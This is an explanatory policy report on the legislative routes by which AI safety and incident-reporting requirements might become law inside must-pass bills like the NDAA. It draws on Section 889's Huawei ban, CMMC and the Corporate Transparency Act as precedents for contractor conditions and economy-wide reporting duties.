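# Legislative vehicles for AI safety, security and incident reporting requirements

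## How a proposal becomes law inside another bill

A legislative vehicle is a bill that Congress expects to pass and to which members attach other proposals, so that everything becomes law together. Many American rules on technology became law this way. The two most common vehicles are the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy and authorizes defence spending each year, and the bills that fund the government.

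Proposals on artificial intelligence now compete for space in larger bills. Some would require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to secure their models and test them for dangerous abilities. Some would require incident reporting, a legal duty to tell a named authority, within a set time, about a defined kind of failure, breach or dangerous behaviour. Others would bind only companies that sell AI to the government. Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (December 2025) described lobbyists from many industries trying to add riders (provisions on a different subject from the main bill) to that year's NDAA, with AI policy at the centre of the fighting. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech lobbying group Chamber of Progress, called the bill "the last train leaving the station in 2025".

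Whether that train has room for a mandatory requirement on AI companies, or only for milder things, depends a good deal on procedure.

### Why most bills die alone

Members introduce about 10,000 bills in each two-year Congress, and about 300 become law, according to the political scientists Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson in LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. Most of the rest never leave committee. The Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024), a research group at the University of Virginia and Vanderbilt, tracked the Senate bills of 2017–2018 that did. Of those, 49% died in the Senate, 20% passed the Senate but never became law, 24% became laws of their own, and 7% became law as part of another bill.

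Floor time is scarce, especially in the Senate, whose rules allow unlimited debate on any issue and amendments on any topic (LSE, 2014). Ending a debate takes three-fifths of the chamber, normally 60 votes. Even a bill with a comfortable majority can therefore take days of floor time, which leaders will not give to a minor bill. A handful of senators used this to block even small public lands bills, such as those that settle who owns a house after a nineteenth-century surveying error. A committee aide quoted in *Just How Unorthodox?* (Reynolds and Hanson, 2023) said that literally nothing of that kind could now get through on its own.

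AI bills face an added obstacle because no single committee has jurisdiction over AI. In the House, Energy and Commerce has a claim through its authority over interstate commerce, and Science, Space and Technology has one through research and technical standards. Judiciary, Homeland Security, Foreign Affairs (for export controls) and Armed Services also have claims. The Senate divides jurisdiction differently. A bill that touches several of these subjects can go to several committees, and any of them can stall it by not acting.

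In the 1960s Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a bill to strengthen federal regulation of vehicle safety, but it made no progress in the Commerce Committee despite having twelve cosponsors. Early the next year the committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, introduced a bill that reused much of Ribicoff's language, which became law in 1966. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson tell this story to make a point about credit, but it also shows that the same idea can fail or succeed depending on who controls the agenda.

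### How often proposals travel inside other bills

The usual statistics on Congress track bills, so they miss proposals that become law inside a different bill. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson) uses a computer to compare the wording of bills that did not pass with the wording of laws from the same Congress, and find complete bills that were inserted into others. Over two decades of lawmaking, about half of all the bills that became law did so as "hitchhikers" of this kind. Counting them doubles the number of members with at least one success, and the members added are more often rank-and-file or in the minority party. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own.

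If anything, the count is too low, since it leaves out bills that Congress enacted only in part and bills from an earlier Congress. In *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, Volden, Wiseman and colleagues applied a looser test to thirty years of laws, counting bills "substantially embedded" in other measures. They found that more bills now become law that way than alone, though the share varies a lot between policy areas. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's much smaller figure of 7% does not contradict this, because it covers only bills that had already got beyond committee, and bills enacted inside other bills often have not.

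*Hitching a Ride* (Krutz, 2001) studies omnibus bills, which combine measures from unrelated policy areas in one very large text. They peaked in the 1980s at about a fifth of all major legislation. Each has a widely supported core, such as the budget, which Krutz calls the nucleus, and a set of attachments that few members read. Asked in 1998 whether he knew the contents of that autumn's spending package, Senator Robert Byrd replied that only God did. Members cast a single vote on the whole bill, and nearly every omnibus bill Krutz identified became law, so the main hurdle for an attachment is being included.

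These numbers don't measure a proposal's chances of becoming law inside another bill. Reynolds and Hanson acknowledge this limit in their own data, since no master list exists of the bills that leaders considered for a package and rejected. Even if half of new laws pass inside other bills, nearly all proposals that try this route could still fail, and the volume of amendments to the defence bill suggests that very many do.

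### The route through the defence bill

The NDAA is treated as a must-pass bill mostly because Congress has passed one for so long. FY2025 was the 64th fiscal year in a row with a defence authorization, and no chairman wants to break the run. The bill itself provides no money; the spending bills do that, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the bill's process notes. Chuzi (2020), in *Can Congress’ ‘Most Successful Bill’ Fix the Legislative Branch?*, points out that the constitution does not require it for funding the military either, and that Congress passes it without the threat of a shutdown. Other programmes, totalling roughly $332 billion in fiscal year 2020, continue without a current authorization. The NDAA's record helps it pass, but also gives negotiators a reason to remove anything that endangers the final vote.

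Work on the annual defense authorization bill starts in late winter with the president's budget request and hearings. In spring the House Armed Services Committee turns to drafts known as marks, one from each subcommittee and one from the chairman. Inclusion in a mark helps a provision because opponents then need the votes to remove it. Committee members also file some 300 to 400 amendments a year, according to *The National Defense Authorization Act* (Thornberry, 2021), a description of the process by a former committee chairman. Staff settle most of the wording in advance, and the committee debates only 40 or 50 amendments. In June 2026 the committee spent 14 hours on the FY2027 bill, considered about 70 amendments and several packages of others, and approved the amended bill 44 to 12, the trade outlet MeriTalk reported.

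At this stage, a provision on a subject under other committees' authority needs clearance, which is their agreement that it may go into the bill. In the House, before a member of Armed Services can offer an amendment in another committee's territory, the chair of that committee must write a letter waiving the right to have the bill referred there. The same applies to the text of the marks. If the chair of Energy and Commerce declines to write the letter, Armed Services will usually not debate a duty that applies to AI companies in general.

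Members can partly get around these jurisdictional limits on the House floor. Any member may file an amendment with the House Rules Committee, including one that jurisdiction kept out of the earlier session, and the committee decides which amendments the House may consider. Members filed 355 amendments to the FY2016 bill and the committee allowed 135; for FY2021, they filed 752 and it allowed 407. Thornberry attributes the growth to the dwindling of other chances to legislate. The majority party controls which amendments are allowed. Of those allowed for FY2021, 46% came from Democrats, then in the majority, 11% from Republicans and 43% from both. An AI amendment that the majority's leaders dislike can be dropped at this stage without anyone voting against it. Amendments that both parties accept are passed as a group, or "en bloc", with very little debate.

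The Senate Armed Services Committee writes its own version, mostly behind closed doors. On the Senate floor, the chair and the senior minority member manage the bill. They collect amendments that no senator opposes into managers' packages, which the Senate adopts by unanimous consent. The Senate has sometimes considered more than 100 amendments to the bill. A single senator can keep a proposal out of a package by objecting. Its sponsor may then ask for a separate vote, but the Senate usually holds only a handful of these. Meanwhile, the White House sends each chamber a list of objections. The list for the House's FY2021 bill covered nearly sixty issues in thirteen pages, graded from "concern" to "strongly object", and negotiators had to guess which would bring a veto.

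The two chambers must then agree on a compromise text. Traditionally, a conference committee negotiates it, with most members drawn from the two Armed Services committees and a few from other committees with a stake in the bill. Staff compare the two bills, settle the small differences and refer the large ones to members. In recent years, the chambers have often skipped the formal conference. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025) reports that the FY2025 compromise moved as a House amendment to a Senate amendment to another bill, H.R. 5009, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024.

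Passing one chamber does little to secure a provision's place in the final law. The House put a repeal of the 2002 authorization for war against Iraq into its FY2020 defence bill, and the conference dropped it. Grossman (2006) found in *Tricameral Legislating* that conference committees also added provisions that neither chamber had passed and removed some that both had. The explanatory statement published with the compromise has a section headed "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted", which is the place to start when tracing a lost AI provision.

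Members cannot amend a conference report. When the compromise takes another form, leaders normally arrange the debate so that members cannot amend that either. Each chamber then votes yes or no on the whole package, including soldiers' pay and every other provision.

### Who lets a rider on

How leaders choose among would-be riders is mostly invisible, so in 2019 Reynolds and Hanson interviewed ten people, nearly all current or former congressional staff, about how stand-alone bills get into omnibus spending packages. They then used plagiarism software to trace such additions in the packages of 2007 to 2016, and found 235, related to 374 separate bills.

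In the accounts they collected, party leaders make the final choice but seldom overrule the committee that has authority over the subject. A former Republican leadership aide said that provisions got in "almost exclusively" because that committee supported them. Under an arrangement that staff call the "Four Corners", the chair and senior minority member of the relevant committee in each chamber must all agree, which gives the minority party a veto. Disputes that they cannot settle go to the party leaders, known as the "Big Four". On this logic, an AI provision that falls to two committees in each chamber would need the agreement of eight people.

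Leaders want additions that gain votes for the package, and they prefer ideas that have been around for a while. About 94% of the additions had earlier been separate bills, although most of those bills had not advanced far. A Senate leadership aide said that a sponsor who shows up the day before is too late. Sponsors have a better chance if they have worked on the issue for months and have run out of other options.

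A contested mandate on a rich industry may still get into an omnibus bill, despite the unfavorable evidence above. Krutz describes these bills as a tool for getting around committee turf wars and veto threats, and he found that controversial measures were more likely than others to be included in packages from an earlier period. The later evidence is partly consistent with this. Each of the four corners can usually get one or two large items that the others dislike, in exchange for its consent. Cosponsorship of the additions was also slightly more partisan than that of public laws in general, averaging 0.32 compared with 0.38 on a scale from 0 (all from one party) to 1 (an even split).

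Reynolds and Hanson are probably the better guide to who holds the veto in the present Congress. They relied on only ten interviews, and committee staff have some interest in stressing how much committees matter, but leadership aides gave the same account. A controversial AI requirement can therefore get into a bill if someone with a veto wants it enough to use one of their own requests on it. Without such a backer, the requirement needs to be uncontroversial, and a real duty on AI developers seldom is.

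### The other vehicles

If a spending bill fails, parts of the government close, which does not happen when the NDAA fails. This makes spending bills harder to vote down and leads party leaders to control them more tightly. The remaining vehicles are narrower.

| Vehicle | When it comes | What it can carry | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDAA | Drafts in spring, final votes usually in December | Defence policy, rules for defence contractors, whole bills from other committees that give clearance | The streak ends and some authorities lapse; spending bills still fund the military |
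| Regular spending bills, often in one omnibus | Due by 1 October, usually late | Money, bans on using money for a purpose, stand-alone bills that leaders add at the end | Partial shutdown |
| Continuing resolution (temporary funding) | Whenever the regular bills are late | Existing funding levels, short extensions of expiring laws, seldom much new policy | Partial shutdown |
| Intelligence authorization act | Yearly, usually as a part of the NDAA | Duties on intelligence agencies and rules for their suppliers | Waits for the next vehicle |
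| Renewal of an expiring law | At the sunset, the date on which the law ends | Changes to that law and close relatives | The law lapses |
| Budget reconciliation | When the majority has agreed on a budget plan | Taxes, spending and debt | No fixed deadline, so it can simply slip |

These vehicles overlap in practice. Thornberry describes the intelligence bill and the State Department's authorization as entire bills "bolted on" to the NDAA. Expiring laws tend to end up in funding bills. For example, the bill tracker LegiList lists a law dated 12 November 2025 whose title includes both "Continuing Appropriations" and "Extensions." A short extension keeps an old law in force but offers little opportunity to add new duties, because leaders want a continuing resolution to be uncontroversial enough to pass quickly. A better opportunity comes when a law that industry or the security agencies value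 lapses, because that forces a real negotiation.

A reporting duty on AI companies does not fit easily into a reconciliation bill. Reconciliation is attractive because the Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority, and the administration wanted to put $350 billion of its FY2027 defence request through it. But the procedure exists for budgets, and the Byrd rule lets senators strike out provisions that have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one.

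The US constitution does not require a bill to keep to one subject, though many state constitutions do. The only limits are Congress's own rules, such as the House rule that amendments must be relevant to the bill and the rules in both chambers against making policy in spending bills. Each chamber can set these rules aside when enough members agree. Congress can therefore regulate AI laboratories in a bill about warships unless members or their leaders block it.

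### Four kinds of provision

News reports often mention "AI safety rules" in the defence bill without specifying whom the rules would bind. The phrase is used for four different things.

A duty on an agency requires part of the government to do something. For example, the FY2027 bill that House Armed Services approved in June 2026 would require the Defense Department to set up an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme to find, track and fix problems with AI systems across the department. Such a programme does not by itself require any company to report anything.

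A voluntary standard is guidance that companies can ignore without penalty. Congress typically tells a body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, to write it. A later law or contract can make the same document compulsory, which is one reason companies put effort into its drafting.

A condition on contractors binds companies that sell, or seek to sell, to the government. Officials apply it by writing the statute's terms into contracts. Such conditions can be costly, and suppliers fight them. At the same June session the committee adopted, on a voice vote, an amendment that would make defence contractors give the military the data and parts it needs to repair its own equipment. Several industry groups had urged the committee to reject it, and the chairman, Mike Rogers, opposed it. For AI, the weakness of such conditions is that they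 don't cover a frontier developer that does no government business, and one that does may be able to comply only for the products it sells to the government.

A duty on every developer covers all those above some threshold of size or capability, whoever their customers are. It needs an authority to receive reports or inspect, and penalties for developers that refuse. Most people imagine this kind of provision when they hear "AI regulation", and nothing in the other three categories has the same effect.

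Committee boundaries affect which AI requirements defence bills contain. The Armed Services committees can impose a duty on the Defense Department or a condition on its suppliers largely within their own jurisdiction. A duty on every developer falls under the commerce committees, and perhaps others, so it needs their clearance. One would therefore expect defence bills to contain many agency duties, some conditions on contractors and few general duties on industry, even if every member of Armed Services favoured the general duties.

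Committee reports on the NDAA also often direct an official to do something by a certain date, but these directions are weaker than any of the forms above. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the NDAA, they are not legally binding, though agencies generally treat them as orders.

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, binds states rather than companies. Floor preemption overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states can still require more. Broader versions also override stricter state laws. A preemption clause can accompany a federal duty, as something companies get in return, or it can come alone, removing state rules without replacing them. Like other provisions, it requires clearance, and it tends to bring governors and state attorneys general into a negotiation that would otherwise involve only committee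 staff.

### Delay, crowding out and dilution

A proposal can fail in a vehicle without being voted down. Three terms describe most of these failures, and each requires different evidence.

Delay means that a proposal survives but takes effect later than its sponsors intended, which can be established from dates alone. The proposal may miss one vehicle and wait for another. If it misses an NDAA, the next one comes a year later, and if a new Congress has begun by then, the sponsor must reintroduce the bill. The proposal may also pass on time but with a distant starting date, or with an instruction that an agency write the rules first.

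A proposal is crowded out when it loses its place because something else took the time, attention or bargaining room. The cause can be an unrelated rider, or a larger dispute about AI that leads negotiators to drop every AI provision to avoid reopening it. This is the hardest of the three explanations to prove, because it requires showing that the proposal would otherwise have been included. Good evidence would be a provision that had clearance, or had passed one chamber without serious opposition, and was then dropped while leaders fought over another. If the responsible committee had refused clearance all along, the proposal failed on its merits or over jurisdiction, not because it was crowded out.

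Dilution means that a proposal becomes law in a weaker form. A duty on every developer may shrink to a condition on contractors, then to a voluntary standard or a study. It may also remain a duty but be weakened by a higher threshold for coverage, a looser definition of an incident or the removal of penalties. Comparing the introduced text with the enacted text can reveal these changes. The comparison is worthwhile even for famous laws, because last-minute changes are common. The political scientist Jeremy Gelman traced the ideas in seven landmark acts back to their first appearance in Congress and found that about 15% of them were added at the end of the process. Not every softening counts as dilution. A sponsor may narrow a definition because the first draft was bad, and a narrower duty that companies obey can be worth more than a broad one that no agency has the staff to enforce.

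## The Huawei ban: a procurement rule in the 2018 defence bill

Section 889 of the FY2019 NDAA, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018, is the usual example of using a defence bill to regulate private companies through what the government buys. The section restricts telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and video surveillance and telecommunications equipment from three others, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. American officials feared that Chinese intelligence services could use the equipment for spying, because Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with them.

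Congress had used larger bills for this purpose before. A 2014 spending act required some civilian agencies to check important computer systems for spying risks before buying them. The FY2018 NDAA banned the whole government from using products from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company. Both measures dealt with the government's own systems. Section 889 is a better precedent for rules on AI companies because it also covers what contractors use in their own businesses.

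### The purchase ban and the use ban

Section 889's purchase ban, in force since 13 August 2019, prohibits federal agencies from buying anything that relies on the listed equipment as a "substantial or essential component" or as critical technology. Its use ban, in force since 13 August 2020, prohibits them from signing, extending or renewing a contract with a company that itself uses such equipment, whether or not the use is for government work. A freight company that moves furniture for an agency therefore has to find out whether its own office phone system depends on Huawei equipment.

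The agencies responsible for federal purchasing rules explained both bans in *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Federal Acquisition Circular 2020–08; Introduction* (2020), a Federal Register document that contains the rule for the use ban. Equipment that can't redirect or inspect users' data is exempt. An agency may also buy a service that connects to another company's network, such as mobile roaming. But this exemption covers only what the agency buys, so a contractor can't rely on it for its own phone or internet service.

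Recipients of federal grants may not buy the equipment with that money either. That restriction also began on 13 August 2020, as the Election Assistance Commission explained in *What is Section 889 of the FY 2019 NDAA?* (2022).

### How the law became a contract clause

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the rulebook for purchases across the government. The Defense Department, NASA and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, write it together. The Defense Department adds rules in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which has a short subpart on section 889's purchase ban. Both contain standard clauses, and the officials who award contracts must include the applicable ones in each contract.

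Agencies normally propose a rule, take public comments, then publish a final rule. When time is short, they can issue an interim rule, which takes effect before they have dealt with the comments. They did this repeatedly for section 889. They published the first interim rule on 13 August 2019, the day the purchase ban began, and a second that December to reduce the paperwork. They published the rule for the use ban on 14 July 2020, thirty days before that ban began, and took comments until 14 September. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Federal Acquisition Circular 2020–09; Introduction* (2020) records a further interim rule on the use ban in late August.

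The agencies blamed the rush on the pandemic and the complexity of the use ban. They couldn't wait, because Congress had set the dates in law and the ban would begin with or without a rule. Without one, they argued, each agency would interpret the law differently, and some companies might refuse government work for fear of lawsuits.

The use ban works mainly through a declaration. Every bidder must make a "reasonable inquiry" and then state whether it uses the listed equipment. For the inquiry, the bidder must check the information it already has about who made its equipment, but it does not have to carry out or commission an audit. A bidder that uses the equipment must give details, such as the brand and model number. If a bidder says it does not, the contracting officer can accept this unless there is a reason to doubt it. This is fairly weak verification, since a company with poor records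 can honestly declare that it found nothing.

A contractor that discovers listed equipment during a contract must report it within one business day. The agencies guessed that about 5% of contractors would file such reports, each filing roughly five per year. Federal contractors therefore already work under a very short reporting deadline, although a Huawei router is much simpler to report than dangerous behaviour by an AI system.

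Many contract terms "flow down", meaning that the main contractor must put them into its contracts with subcontractors. The purchase ban flows down to every subcontractor, but the use ban does not, because the law applies it only to companies that contract directly with an agency. The same wording in an AI law would leave a large gap. If an agency got a developer's model through a contract with a cloud company, the condition would bind the cloud company but might not bind the developer.

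Agency heads could waive the use ban case by case, but none of these waivers could last beyond 13 August 2022. A company seeking a waiver had to justify the extra time, list the equipment it used and present a plan for removing it. The agency then had to consult the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and notify Congress. The Director could also grant waivers, and the law set no expiry date for those. The agencies expected a waiver to take at least a few weeks, and an agency in a hurry could choose a bidder that didn't need one.

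Nobody routinely checks the declarations, but a company that lies in one takes a considerable legal risk. A false declaration is a breach of contract, for which the government can end the contract and seek damages. The government may also sue under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government that lets private whistleblowers sue on its behalf.

### Far beyond defence suppliers

The use ban covers contracts with all executive agencies, including those for the smallest purchases and for ordinary commercial goods. The agencies expected it to affect industries such as health care, education, car making, building management and freight. In early 2020, about 388,000 companies were registered to bid for federal work. About 103,000 won federal work in an average year, and nearly three-quarters of those were small businesses.

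The agencies estimated the cost to industry at $12 billion or more in the first year and at least $2.4 billion in each later year. About $11 billion of the first-year figure is for filling in declarations, which they assumed would take three hours, at $94.76 an hour, for each of about 39 million contract awards. They expected the government to spend another $11 billion reviewing the declarations.

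These figures are a poor guide to what section 889 cost. They probably overstate the paperwork, since a company that wins hundreds of contracts is unlikely to repeat the whole exercise each time, and the agencies were preparing to let most companies make one declaration a year. But the total leaves out the cost of investigating supply chains and of removing and replacing equipment, because the agencies had no reliable data on either. Replacement could easily be a larger burden than the paperwork for a company with a lot of Huawei equipment.

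### Paying to replace the equipment

Congress did pay for some replacement through a different law, the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which it passed in 2020. The act set up a programme at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reimburse telecommunications providers for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment. Federal contractors in general cannot claim from it for the cost of complying with section 889.

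Congress provided the money in two bills, four years apart. The first, a spending bill called the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, provided $1.9 billion, which was far too little. In May 2024 the FCC (2024) again told Congress that the programme needed about $4.98 billion. Providers that had received only a share of their approved costs still had to remove all the equipment. In December the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned members of Congress that some providers feared they would have to shut down parts of their networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Defense Bill Has $3 Billion for FCC's 'Rip and Replace' Program*.

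Later that month the FY2025 NDAA allowed the FCC to borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury to cover the gap. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau and Office of Managing Director Announce Additional Congressional Funding* (2024) explains that the provision was part of a separate bill on spectrum and secure technology that Congress had put inside the defence act. The defence act normally provides no money, and borrowing authority was a way around that. Broadband Breakfast's *Rip and Replace Funding Available, FCC Says* (2025) reported that the money became available in April 2025, about five years after Congress created the programme. If an AI security requirement forces companies or agencies to replace expensive systems, its sponsors may need a second vehicle for the funding, and they can't count on getting one soon.

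### CMMC, a much slower contractor duty

Section 889 took effect quickly for a contractor rule, whereas the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) has taken much longer. An older DFARS clause already required defence contractors to protect sensitive information and report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but it gave the Pentagon no way to verify a company's protections before awarding a contract. The FY2020 NDAA directed the Secretary of Defense to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for contractors, and CMMC partly carries out that instruction by adding a way to verify contractors' protections before award.

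The final rule, in the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), gives the main dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2020 | The Pentagon publishes an interim DFARS rule on assessing contractors' cybersecurity |
| 26 December 2023 | It proposes detailed rules for the CMMC programme |
| 15 August 2024 | It proposes the matching contract requirements |
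| 15 October 2024 | It publishes the final programme rules, effective 16 December |
| 10 September 2025 | It publishes the final DFARS rule |
| 10 November 2025 | The clause takes effect, at first only in contracts that Pentagon offices select |
| 10 November 2028 | The clause extends to nearly all contracts in which the company's systems handle protected information |

More than five years passed between the interim rule and the clause, and the phase-in adds another three. The Pentagon wanted a gradual start so as to limit the cost to small companies and the disruption to its own suppliers.

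CMMC has three levels. Companies at the lowest level assess themselves every year. The middle level covers more sensitive information and can require a certificate from an independent assessor, valid for up to three years. A Pentagon assessment centre assesses companies at the highest level. At every level, a company official must confirm each year that the company still complies. McGuireWoods' *Department of Defense Issues Final Rule on Cybersecurity Standards for Contractors* (2025), a law firm's note to contractors, warned that those who fall short risk False Claims Act cases and challenges to their contract awards.

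The requirements also apply to every subcontractor whose systems handle the protected information. This is why the Pentagon expects CMMC to reach about 338,000 companies, of which 62% would need only the lowest level. That total relies heavily on guesses, including that each contract has two bidders and each bidder has five subcontractors. Main contractors must ensure their subcontractors comply, but they can't look up a subcontractor's status in the Pentagon's database, so they have to ask for proof.

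The Pentagon also dropped a proposed reporting duty. Its 2024 draft clause would have made contractors notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of any "lapses in information security" or changes in their certification status. Several commenters asked what counted as a lapse, and several wanted the duty removed. The Pentagon removed it, reasoning that the older clause on cyber incidents and the yearly confirmations were enough. The new duty may well have added little. But an agency could also drop a vaguely worded AI incident reporting duty years after Congress passed the underlying law, so sponsors who want a particular report would do better to define it in the statute.

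Section 889 probably took effect faster than CMMC because of what Congress asked for. In section 889, Congress named the companies and fixed the dates, and bidders only had to make a declaration. For CMMC, it asked for a framework, which the Pentagon had to design before anyone could comply, and independent certification requires enough qualified assessors. Fixed dates have drawbacks too, as the rushed rule of July 2020 shows. Security requirements for AI are much closer to CMMC than to a list of banned suppliers, and the AI security framework for contractors in the FY2026 defence act follows CMMC's slower model.

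### What purchasing power cannot do

Section 889 does not make it illegal for a private company to own Huawei equipment, and a company that turns down federal contracts is not subject to the ban on using it. The agencies, in listing likely compliance costs, described removing the equipment as something a company might decide to do to stay eligible for federal work.

They also predicted that some companies would leave the federal market, reducing competition and raising prices. They thought the risk was higher in innovative fields such as digital services, and they noted that the government is only a small customer in some industries. Both points apply to frontier AI developers, which sell mostly to private businesses and consumers. A large AI developer could probably survive losing its Pentagon contracts, which a shipbuilder might not. A condition that the developer considers too costly might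 therefore deprive the government of a useful model without making the model any safer for everyone else.

For companies that do want federal work, the drafting determines how much of their business the condition covers. CMMC applies only to systems that handle protected government information, so a company can keep its other systems outside it. An AI rule modelled on CMMC might require security for the version of a model that the Pentagon uses but not for the developer's research computers. The use ban in section 889 also covers the contractor's commercial operations. A similar AI rule could, at least in principle, require a developer to secure every model it trains as a condition of selling any of them to the government. For developers that accept the condition, this would come fairly close to a general duty.

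Exemptions can undo much of this. CMMC leaves out contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products, while section 889 includes them. AI developers often sell the government much the same products they sell everyone else, so an off-the-shelf exemption could exclude many of those sales from an AI rule. The proposals in the FY2027 defence bill to make AI suppliers report incidents face the same coverage problem.

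Another weak point is that the use ban, as the agencies wrote it in 2020, applied only to the legal entity that signed the contract. The agencies were considering whether to extend it to that entity's American parents, subsidiaries and affiliates. If an AI rule had the same limit, a developer could sell to the government through a subsidiary and keep the parent company, which trains the models, outside the rule.

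## The Corporate Transparency Act: a general reporting duty in a defence bill

Unlike the Huawei ban and CMMC, which bind only companies that want government work, the Corporate Transparency Act required tens of millions of ordinary companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. Congress passed it inside the FY2021 NDAA, which shows that a defence bill can regulate more than the military and its suppliers. Almost none of the companies the act originally covered has to report today, although Congress has not repealed it.

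### Who had to report

Congress wanted to expose the owners of shell companies, which exist on paper but do little business and which criminals use to hide money. The reporting duty applied to corporations, limited liability companies and similar entities that register with a state or tribal office, including foreign companies that register to do business in the United States. Each had to give the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, identifying details about itself and its "beneficial owners", the people who own at least 25% of it or have substantial control over it. Companies created from 2024 onwards also had to name the people who filed the papers to set them up. The act exempted several categories, such as banks and larger companies with an American office and staff, so most of the companies it covered were small.

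FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) gives the original deadlines. Companies that existed before 2024 had until 1 January 2025 to file, those created during 2024 had 90 days, and those created later had 30 days. A company also had to correct its report when the details changed. Under the act, a person who wilfully fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, and a court can add a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison.

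The duty covered nearly 33 million companies, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. FinCEN estimated that the first reports would cost $21.7 billion in staff time in the first year, or roughly $660 per company. That total is well above the agencies' first-year estimate for section 889's use ban.

### How it got into the defence bill

In 2008, Senator Carl Levin introduced a bill to make companies disclose their owners, and he and others kept reintroducing versions of it. The House passed one, sponsored by Representative Carolyn Maloney, in October 2019, but the Senate never voted on it. The House then added the proposal to its FY2021 defence bill, and negotiators kept it in the compromise text. Most of the successful riders that Reynolds and Hanson traced had also started as separate bills.

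The proposal was part of a larger package, the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which takes up a whole division of the defence act. The package needed clearance from the House Financial Services and Senate Banking committees, which have jurisdiction over money laundering. It had support in both parties. Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, championed it, and his Republican colleague Chuck Grassley had cosponsored an earlier version with the Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse. Banks also supported it because they already had to collect ownership details from business customers and hoped a government register would make this easier.

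President Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, mainly because it did not repeal internet companies' legal protection for what their users post and because it would rename military bases that honoured Confederate officers. His objections had little to do with company ownership. Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021, which Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) gives as the date the act became law. Being part of the defence bill protected the ownership rule, because a president can't veto part of a bill. The 2019 House vote on the proposal was 249 to 173, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so it might have failed as a separate bill if a president had opposed it.

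Congress can use an NDAA to impose a reporting duty on the whole economy. The practical obstacle is committee clearance, which supporters of the Corporate Transparency Act had twelve years to work on.

### Four years to the first main deadline

Congress left the details to the Treasury. FinCEN published its reporting rule on 30 September 2022, and the rule took effect on 1 January 2024. The act let FinCEN give existing companies up to two years from that date to report, but FinCEN gave them one. The main deadline therefore fell on 1 January 2025, four years after enactment and nineteen days before Trump returned to office.

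By then opponents had sued in several courts. A federal judge in Alabama held the act unconstitutional in 2024, but his order protected only the people and companies in that case. In December a judge in Texas blocked the act nationwide, and a series of reversals followed. Land Line's *BOI reporting*, a guide for owner-operators in trucking, describes the confusion this caused just before the deadline.

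| Date | Event | Duty on American companies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | A Texas judge blocks the act and its deadlines nationwide | Suspended |
| 23 December 2024 | An appeals court lifts the order | In force |
| 26 December 2024 | A different panel of the same court restores it | Suspended |
| 7 January 2025 | A second Texas judge suspends the reporting rule | Suspended |
| 23 January 2025 | The Supreme Court lifts the first judge's order, but the second remains | Suspended |
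| 18 February 2025 | The second judge lifts his own order, and FinCEN sets a new deadline of 21 March | In force |
| 2 March 2025 | The Treasury announces that it will not enforce the act against American companies | On paper only |
| 26 March 2025 | FinCEN publishes an interim rule exempting them | Removed |

None of these temporary orders settled whether the act was constitutional. In December 2025, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, upheld the act in the Alabama case. Hunton's *Corporate Transparency Act Update*, another law firm's note, explains that the court rejected arguments that the act exceeded Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce and that it violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches.

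The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to review the Eleventh Circuit's decision. The Trump administration, which had by then exempted them from reporting, filed a brief in August 2026 that defended the act and asked the court not to take the case. On 5 October the court declined to hear this challenge and one from the National Federation of Independent Business, a lobby for small firms (Pinner, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*). The refusal leaves the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in place but does not mean that the justices agree with it.

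### How the Treasury exempted American companies

The act allows the Treasury Secretary to exempt "any entity or class of entities" from reporting. The Secretary must first find that reports from that class would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to security and law enforcement agencies, and the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree in writing. In March 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used this power to exempt every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies that register there must still report, but FinCEN used a separate power to let them leave their American owners out of their reports.

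The official reason was cost. *Advocacy Commends FinCEN Interim Final Rule on Beneficial Ownership* (2025), from the SBA Office of Advocacy, which speaks for small firms within the federal government, put the savings at $6.7 billion a year over ten years. Bessent also argued that the vast majority of small businesses are legitimate, which is true but a weak argument against a register meant to find the exceptions. Two county prosecutors who are now suing the Treasury argue that investigators can't know in advance which companies they will need to examine, so the information has to exist beforehand. Without it, they say, investigators must subpoena one bank after another. A better argument for the exemption would be that criminals lie on the forms or fail to file them, so honest firms bear the cost and the police learn little. It is hard to tell how often that would have happened, because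 the register never operated at full scale.

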